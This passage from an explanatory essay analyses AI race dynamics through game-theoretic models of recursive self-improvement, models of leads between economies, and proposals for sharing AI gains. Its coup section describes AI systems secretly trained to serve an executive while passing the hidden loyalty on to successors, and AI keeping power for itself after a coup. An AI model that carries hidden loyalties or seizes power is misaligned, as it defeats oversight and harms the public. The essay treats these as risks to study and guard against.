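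If the damage from each process adds up, the game implies that developers who fear recursive self-improvement would stop, since most people with that fear would put *r* well above 3/2. But suppose recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no risk. With *r* at 3/2, a developer that starts gets −0.5 whatever its rival does. A developer that holds back gets 0 if its rival does too and −1.5 if its rival starts, so each should do what it expects the other to do.

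Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, though, the other may as well enjoy them too. They might end up in this absurd position through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops now sold only huge ones. AI companies similarly got used to everyone pushing ahead when the systems were less dangerous.

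A developer who argues that "they will do it anyway" needs to be more confident of this as the danger grows. When *r* is 3/2, starting is the better choice if the chance that the rival will start is above one in three. When *r* is 10, the chance has to be above nine in ten. A believable promise by one developer not to start could therefore be enough to stop the other.

Conitzer thinks the damage from the two processes probably adds up only partly. If *r* is 3/2, the coordination problem remains as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

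The game has only two developers, who agree about the risk and make a single choice. Real developers disagree about the risk and can slide gradually into recursive self-improvement, and many attempts will not work. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could make crossing it a deliberate decision. The game also leaves out the billions of people who would share the damage but have no say in whether anyone starts.

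### How careful a racing team would be

Developers also choose how carefully to proceed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that every team races, and ask how much safety each gives up. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

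"Racing to the Precipice" uses "enmity" for how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity would be high if the winner kept all the gains.

Suppose *n* equally careful teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth its safety level times its enmity. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when safety equals μ/(*n* × enmity).

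The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1, which means that dropping all precautions makes up for the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
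| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case. This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that unequal gains make the process more dangerous. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

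More surprisingly, information makes the race in the model more dangerous. When teams can see that they are close together, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason for caution about publishing progress figures, which Anthropic has encouraged its competitors to do, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). But the model covers only information about capability. Its teams cannot make agreements or check each other's precautions, and outside inspectors could help real teams do both.

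The size of the danger depends on how much time a team saves by skipping precautions. If skipping them saves little time, a team has almost no reason to do it. For some self-modifying systems, verification takes most of the effort spent on improvement, so skipping it could save a lot of time.

### Would a small lead grow or shrink?

Being first is worth much more if rivals can never catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same path. Suppose an economy's output is inversely proportional to the time left before it would become infinite, and a follower is one year behind. The leader's output is 1.1 times the follower's when the leader has ten years left, 2 times with one year left, and 13 times with one month left. Under exponential growth, the ratio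 would stay the same.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies in which AI can do all human work. The gap between them widens if better AI speeds up further AI research, if wide use of AI produces data that improves the technology, or if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. The gap closes as knowledge spreads, the follower imitates the leader, and the leader runs out of new uses for AI. A hardware shortage also slows the leader, unless it can pay to relieve the shortage faster than the follower can.

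A leader can extend its lead without recursive self-improvement. Suppose it leads in both technology and the use of AI, and each lead would shrink by 20% a year on its own. Suppose also that each unit of lead in one adds 0.3 units a year to the lead in the other. Both leads then grow, because the product of the two effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of the two rates of decline (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If each effect were only 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and both leads would disappear.

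Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and an initial advantage of 3 to 24 months. In about half of them, the leading economy's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the economies converged. A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. That depended on the strength of the feedback.

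These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for the effect of better AI on AI research. In five-eighths of that range, a technological lead grows by itself. About 2,500 of the simulations would fall in that part, and 1,942 of them (roughly 78%) ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (roughly 5%) did. This contrast is more useful than the overall shares, and it suggests that a huge and lasting lead depends mostly on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to make the lead grow by itself.

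Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover by restricting the leader's access to chips and its ability to build more hardware, starting once the leader was five times as rich. In simulations that had been heading for a hundredfold gap, the strongest restrictions prevented that gap 93% of the time without self-reinforcing AI research, but only 12% with it. Governments that take this result seriously have a reason to act early, by racing or by obstructing the leader, and both could make the process less safe.

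The model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control. In the model, the leader can always use the most advanced AI reliably, which a rushed developer may be unable to do.

### A lone leader and political power

A large enough lead in AI might bring political power as well as money. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems loyal only to the leader replaced these people, the leader would no longer need their consent, and strikes would be much less effective.

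The loyalty could also be secret. An executive could have the AI systems that do a company's research train the next model to serve the executive while appearing to serve everyone, and that model could pass the hidden loyalty on to its successors. With no human researchers left, nobody could report it. Techniques that keep a system's goals stable through self-modification would preserve this loyalty as well as any other goal.

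A small group with exclusive access to the best AI systems might not need to hide anything from them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gather power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that such a group could design new weapons or hack the armed forces' autonomous systems. It might need to control only a fraction of those forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

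However, a group could own the best model without commanding an army. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone predicting one should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The coup argument offers such an explanation, but it is strongest for a country that has already handed much of its military over to machines. Elsewhere, the group would have to build or take over enough weapons before anyone stopped it.

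In an online discussion of the coup argument, one commenter objected that a coup might prevent a worse takeover by AI. Suppose a coup would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a coup always prevented an AI takeover, it would do less expected damage whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10%.

The reply was that a coup would make it easier for AI to take over. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would have to trust AI systems without people to check them. If the AI kept power for itself in one out of five coups, the average loss from a coup would rise from 10% to 28%. Many safeguards, such as testing models for hidden goals, reduce both dangers, so people rarely have to choose which one to reduce.

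Another commenter worried that fear of a coup could speed up the race, as leaders try to get power before their enemies do. Each leader has only a small chance of ending up in charge, so most have a selfish reason to prevent anyone from doing so, but leaders tend to overrate their chances.

### Restricted access

Developers can try to reduce misuse by limiting who can use their most dangerous systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A security company can look for flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar tool, and Anthropic can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

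But restricted access also creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, links Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws to the danger of someone hacking autonomous weapons. A list of approved customers doesn't limit what the developer's own staff can do, so outsiders also need to be able to inspect records of internal use. Governments can control access too. According to Field, the US government temporarily suspended access to Mythos.

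A restriction can protect a company's lead as well as the public. Willison (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited how well Fable 5 helped with building frontier AI systems. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document but would not tell users when it affected their answers. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development, and it expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed down after researchers protested. Under the policy, a rival's researcher could not have known whether an idea had failed or the model's help had been limited, while Anthropic would have kept full use of the model for its own research.

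The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, proposed the opposite rule. The laboratory with the best model would let everyone else use it but promise not to use the model for its own frontier research. Howard argued that the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. He doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement, but thinks a company that wants to slow it should accept this rule.

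Howard's proposal would make a lead much less valuable, which should weaken the race. But it would not stop frontier models from improving. A close rival could use the best model to build a slightly better one. The rule would then bind the rival and free the former leader, and the two could go on overtaking each other indefinitely. Outsiders would also struggle to check that the leader was keeping its promise, because research happens inside the company.

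### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up far more control than one that sells access. Anyone can copy the weights and run them privately, so the developer can't see how people use them, repair a fault in every copy or recall the model if it proves dangerous. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training. This is especially serious for a self-modifying system, since each copy could develop differently and a shutdown order would not reach them all.

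In return, open weights make it harder for one company or government to cut off everyone else's access. Independent researchers can examine the model directly, and developers who are behind can catch up more easily. But open weights don't make everyone equally powerful. A company with a million chips can run far more copies than a university with a hundred, and the company can publish an old model while keeping a better one private.

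Wider access would also bring more players into Conitzer's game. If *n* developers each start a process and the damage adds up, each ends up with 1 − *nr*. With two developers, both end up worse off than if neither had started when *r* is above 1/2. With ten, the threshold falls to 1/10, although each developer would still start. Open weights therefore suit models that are useful but can't cause a widespread disaster, and the case for them weakens as models become able to improve themselves.

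### What insiders say

In the interviews behind Field's essay, 20 of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). When they discussed why companies might keep such systems to themselves, 12 mentioned competitive advantage and 10 scarce computing power, which a company could use for research instead of serving customers. Only six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous capabilities.

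The main pressure to release systems was also financial. Ten researchers thought companies would have to release their best systems to earn revenue and satisfy investors. One startup founder said laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Field expects an "incentive flip" once a system is worth more as a researcher than as a product. The public would then no longer see the most capable systems, just as they became most important.

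The researchers were less worried about unequal gains than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but Field and colleagues found that concern in only six interviews, and concern about a conflict between commercial incentives and safety in only three. By contrast, 18 researchers feared that automated research would make every other risk worse. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think now.

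A year later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race. Coxon had worked on training methods there for four months, and before that at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. In Coxon's view, Anthropic's staff had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

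Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon added that many executives express fear in private but choose milder words for the press.

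Coxon left two months before receiving any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The warning was therefore probably not meant to promote the company, although Coxon still owned a stake in OpenAI. The forecast could still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

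Coxon also told Axios that Anthropic had not compromised safety to beat its competitors, as far as Coxon had seen. Coxon feared that the company would have to cut corners later, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was already helping people justify going ahead. This is good evidence that staff feel the pressure the models describe, but not evidence that it has already made a system less safe.

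The companies' public positions differ. ABC News reports that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but says rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue". Elon Musk has said that people are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improves its models. A company that believes it will keep its own promises has some reason to want to finish before xAI does.

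But the belief that the most responsible company should win can't justify every race, and several companies may each think they are the most responsible. Suppose a careful company would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it took its time, and its rival a 30% chance. Racing raises these risks to 25% and 40%, and each company is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 32.5%, higher than the 30% if the careful company had stayed out and let its rival take its time.

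## Could the gains be shared in a way that also improves safety?

If developers take risks partly because the winner keeps the gains, sharing the gains might make them more careful. Most sharing proposals have another purpose, such as reducing inequality or replacing lost tax revenue. Some would still make developers more careful, but others would make no difference or encourage them to go faster. The table compares the main proposals as they stood in late 2026.

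| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | Trigger | Ways around it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company that signs it | People worldwide | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Hiding or never reporting profits | No leading company known to have signed |
| Tax on AI use | Consumers | The government | Each sale | Running models privately | Ordinary sales taxes only |
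| Tax on computing or AI capital | Owners | The government | Ownership | Moving chips or profits abroad | Proposals |
| Public stake | Existing shareholders | A public fund | Size of the AI business | Moving or splitting the company | US bill and talks, no federal fund |
| Cash or computing allowance | Taxpayers or AI companies | Every resident | Usually a yearly date | Funders can evade the tax behind it | No national AI-funded scheme known |
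| International benefit sharing | Leading countries or companies | Other countries | Joining an agreement | Secret projects, broken promises | Draft treaties |

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). It would owe 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

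For example, a company that earned $5 trillion when gross world product was $268 trillion would owe $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit. The average rate would pass 25% only if a company's profit exceeded about 13% of gross world product.

The promise was cheap in 2019, when a company might have seen only a 1% chance of such profits, decades away. The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal, because American courts judge a corporate donation by what the company knew when it made the commitment. But signing gets more expensive as success becomes more likely, so the leading companies now have the most reason to refuse.

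O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but their clause needs only the consent of individual companies and can send money across borders. They worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying. Recursive self-improvement adds a simpler way to do this, because a company that spends all its revenue on building the next system has no profit to share. Anthropic would have owed nothing for the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss.

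### Taxes on AI

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe two stages of an economy in which AI does most of the work. In the first, people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes raise little revenue, so governments rely on consumption taxes. A tax on the tokens a model processes suits this stage if only final customers pay it. A tax on chips or robots is a second choice because it would discourage useful investment.

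In the second stage, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, so taxes on human consumption no longer reach most of the economy. Governments would tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, because whatever people take now can't grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. At that rate, capital that would otherwise grow by 10% a year would still grow by about 6%.

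That tax depends on people keeping enough control of the AI systems to make them pay. Collecting it from human owners could be hard too. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* notes that owners of capital can postpone taxes, claim deductions and move income between countries. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments could enforce a token tax through the existing infrastructure for overseeing computing. Governments would still have trouble taxing someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

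These taxes would do little to slow a race. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use from token taxes and AI development from computing taxes, so a company could use an AI to build its successor without paying either. They study taxes only as a source of revenue and leave out those meant to reduce the risk of disaster. A tax on computing for AI research might slow the feedback loop, but it would also reduce the investment they want to protect.

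### Taxing those who gain most

Jackson and Kanik look for taxes that leave every group of workers better off than before AI. When AI companies compete, the government can tax the people who build AI and pay the money to those whose work AI replaces. The table applies their formulas to the same simplified economy as before, with two equal-sized groups of workers.

| AI productivity compared with first adoption | Tax on AI builders that restores the other group's old wage | Tax that gives both groups the same income |
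|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 25% |
| 4 times | 25% | 38% |
| 16 times | 19% | 47% |
| 100 times | 9% | 50% |

The tax rate needed to restore displaced workers to their old wage rises at first, because their wages fall quickly. It later declines, as the builders' incomes grow much faster than the cost of compensation. Equal sharing requires an ever-higher rate because the gap between the groups keeps widening. Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes don't affect how much anyone works, so real rates would have to account for people working less or moving abroad.

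If one company controls the supply of AI, the government has to tax the builders as well as the company until its profits are large enough to compensate displaced workers. The best solution in the model is to cap the price of AI at the competitive level or tax away all the monopoly's profits. Either policy, combined with taxes on the builders, can leave all workers better off than under the monopoly.

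Both policies also speed up the use of AI. More AI is always better in the model because it leaves out accidents, but if the technology were dangerous, slower use under a monopoly could be an advantage. The 100% tax also relies on the assumption that a company with no profit to gain would produce as much as a competitive industry. A real company might stop producing altogether, which would be bad for output but possibly good for safety.

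### Public stakes and allowances

A public stake makes the government a part owner of the company. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest American AI companies to give half of their stock to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. But the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends to provide this, because half would go to other shareholders. If the companies reinvested the money instead, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, and would lose votes.

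Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, describes the bill's measures against evasion. The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts and make them separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days. It also has rules for companies based abroad. The penalty for not handing over the stock is only $1 million, though the company would still owe the stock.

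Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Sam Altman has suggested a 5% government stake in AI companies. President Trump was also exploring government stakes, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*. In a survey reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 69% of Americans supported a larger transfer of half the companies' stock. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects some large public pension funds to profit from AI long before any of these proposals takes effect.

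Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block dangerous projects. This could improve safety more than the payments would, since the commission could refuse even a profitable project. But a government that relies on AI dividends has a reason to let the companies hurry. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in a post Leddy cites that the government cannot regulate neutrally if it owns part of the industry. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation.

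The commission would also hold half the votes in every large American AI company, which would concentrate a great deal of power. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. These rules offer some protection against someone using AI to stage a coup, but only while Congress can enforce them.

A government could pay people an allowance from such a fund or from taxes. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, under which everyone would own shares in AI companies. Owners would gain automatically if AI transformed the economy, but those who needed money early might sell their shares and miss most of the gains.

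A computing allowance would give each person a set amount of time on AI chips. Many people would have little use for it unless they could sell it. If they could, the allowance would work much like cash, and a large developer might buy most of the computing time for its own research. An allowance makes the race between developers safer only if paying for it reduces what they gain from taking risks.

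### A transfer in Conitzer's game

Conitzer's two-player game has no payments, so the following calculation is an extension and not a result from the paper. As before, a developer that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and each process does expected damage of *r* to both players. The developer must now give a share *b* of its gain to the other player.

Starting changes the developer's payoff by 1 − *b* − *r*, so a self-interested developer starts only if 1 − *b* is greater than *r*. When *r* is 3/4, giving away more than 1/4 of the gains removes the incentive to start. When *r* is 1/4, the developer can give away half and still have a reason to start.

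| Damage (*r*) | Share (*b*) | Both start | Only one starts: payoff to that developer | Payoff to the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 each | 0.25 | 0.25 | Both start |
| 3/4 | 1/10 | −0.5 each | 0.15 | −0.65 | Both start |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | −0.5 each | −0.25 | −0.25 | Neither starts |

With two players, sharing half the gain works especially well because each developer then starts only when *r* is below 1/2, which is exactly when both are better off if both start. Sharing more could prevent useful development, and sharing less could allow harmful development. If ten players suffered the damage equally, the developer would have to give away 90% of the gain to make its interests match everyone's. A 5% stake, or the roughly 10% payment in the Windfall Clause example, would stop only developers who were already close to holding back.

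Sharing the gains makes a developer more cautious only if it reduces the developer's own gain. If the other player gains 1/2 and the developer loses nothing, for instance through cheaper medicines, starting is still worth 1 − *r* to the developer. When *r* is 3/4, both players still start, although each ends up with 0 rather than −0.5. So low prices can spread the benefits widely without making anyone more cautious.

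The way the share is calculated also matters. If the developer may subtract its own damage from its gain before sharing, starting is worth (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*), which is positive whenever *r* is below 1, so the developer again has an incentive to start, however large the share. Economists like taxes on excess profits because such taxes leave investment decisions unchanged, but a tax meant to prevent dangerous projects has to change those decisions.

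Who receives the gains does not matter in this game, but it does in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams cut precautions because they mind losing to a rival. If teams initially consider losing as bad as a disaster, a promise that the winner will give the loser a third of the gains halves their enmity. When there are two teams and each knows only its own capability, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 56%. Giving the same share to the winner's own citizens would not reduce the fear of losing to a foreign rival.

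### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that promises are credible, the players are equal, and everyone knows and agrees on the risk. In practice, a developer might expect to avoid paying. When *r* is 3/4, a promise to share half the gain deters the developer only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than 50%. A promise could reassure the public without deterring a developer that planned to break it.

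Developers may also gain different amounts. At the same level of risk, a developer that expects to gain 2 instead of 1 would hold back only if it had to give away more than 62.5% of its gain. A single rate for every company could therefore stop the weaker ones but leave the strongest with a reason to start.

Disagreement about the risk is harder to fix. If *r* is really 3/4 but a developer believes it is 1/4, only a share above 3/4 will stop that developer. But the same share would also stop a developer for whom the risk really was 1/4. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxes meant to make developers pay for social harm fail to give the best result because developers have different beliefs, which the regulator can't observe.

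Instead, they propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial and use its results to decide on public release. This would suit an ordinary AI product. But for a system that a company uses to build the system's successor, the regulator would have to act before internal use, and a trial might miss a fault that appears only after many updates.

The calculation also assumes that the damage from two processes adds up. If a second process adds no risk, a developer whose rival has already started always gains by starting too, unless it must give away the whole gain. Sharing part of the gain can still help while a developer is unsure whether its rival will start. When *r* is 3/2, a developer that keeps all its gain starts only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If it must share half, that threshold rises to two in three.

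### Benefits in return for safety commitments

A country that gives up its own attempt at recursive self-improvement could receive something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. A leading country could provide chips, let others use its models under supervision, or send money.

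When *r* is 3/4, a second country gains 0.25 by starting a process and does 0.75 of damage to the leader. If the leader pays the second country any amount between those two not to start, both do better than if the second country had started. But the leader must also hold back, because if it starts and pays the other 0.5 to stay out, both end up with −0.25, worse than if neither had started.

Several proposals combine benefits with restrictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the idea of offering AI resources and technology to countries that join, and of limiting trade in AI products with countries that inspectors have not certified. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that members of a joint safety project could license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023)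 pairs a limit on computing with a duty to help distribute AI's benefits. That duty is only to collaborate "in good-faith", so a country deciding whether to accept the limit would not know how much it would receive.

The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a similar treaty for AI and how overseeing computing could help enforce it. Inspectors can look for the enriched uranium that a bomb needs, but the same AI chips can run a hospital's software or help train a dangerous successor system. Rewards for restraint could also lead countries to announce risky projects so that others would pay them to stop.

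Sharing technology may spread the danger even if every country is honest. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread technology with harmful uses and give leading laboratories less reason to do safety research themselves. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that sharing some kinds of information with more national AI safety institutes makes leaks more likely and more damaging. Money is safer to share, and supervised access to a model is safer to share than its weights because the provider can withdraw access.

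The ability to withdraw access also makes a leader's promise to share less trustworthy. The leader could cut off a country that had broken no rules, or stop sending money once it no longer needed that country's cooperation. Chips inside another country are much harder to take back, but also easier to misuse. The forms of sharing that best protect the recipient therefore tend to spread the most dangerous capabilities.

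A large shift in power would make this problem worse. If the leader's income became 100 times the follower's, giving away 1% of it would double the follower's income. The leader could easily afford the payment, but the follower might no longer have any way to demand it. Making payments early, or placing shares with an independent trustee beforehand, would reduce the need for trust. Countries that make essential chip equipment could also supply it in stages, each time in return for evidence that the leader was keeping its safety commitments. They would lose that leverage once the leader could make the equipment itself, and its AI systems might help it learn how.
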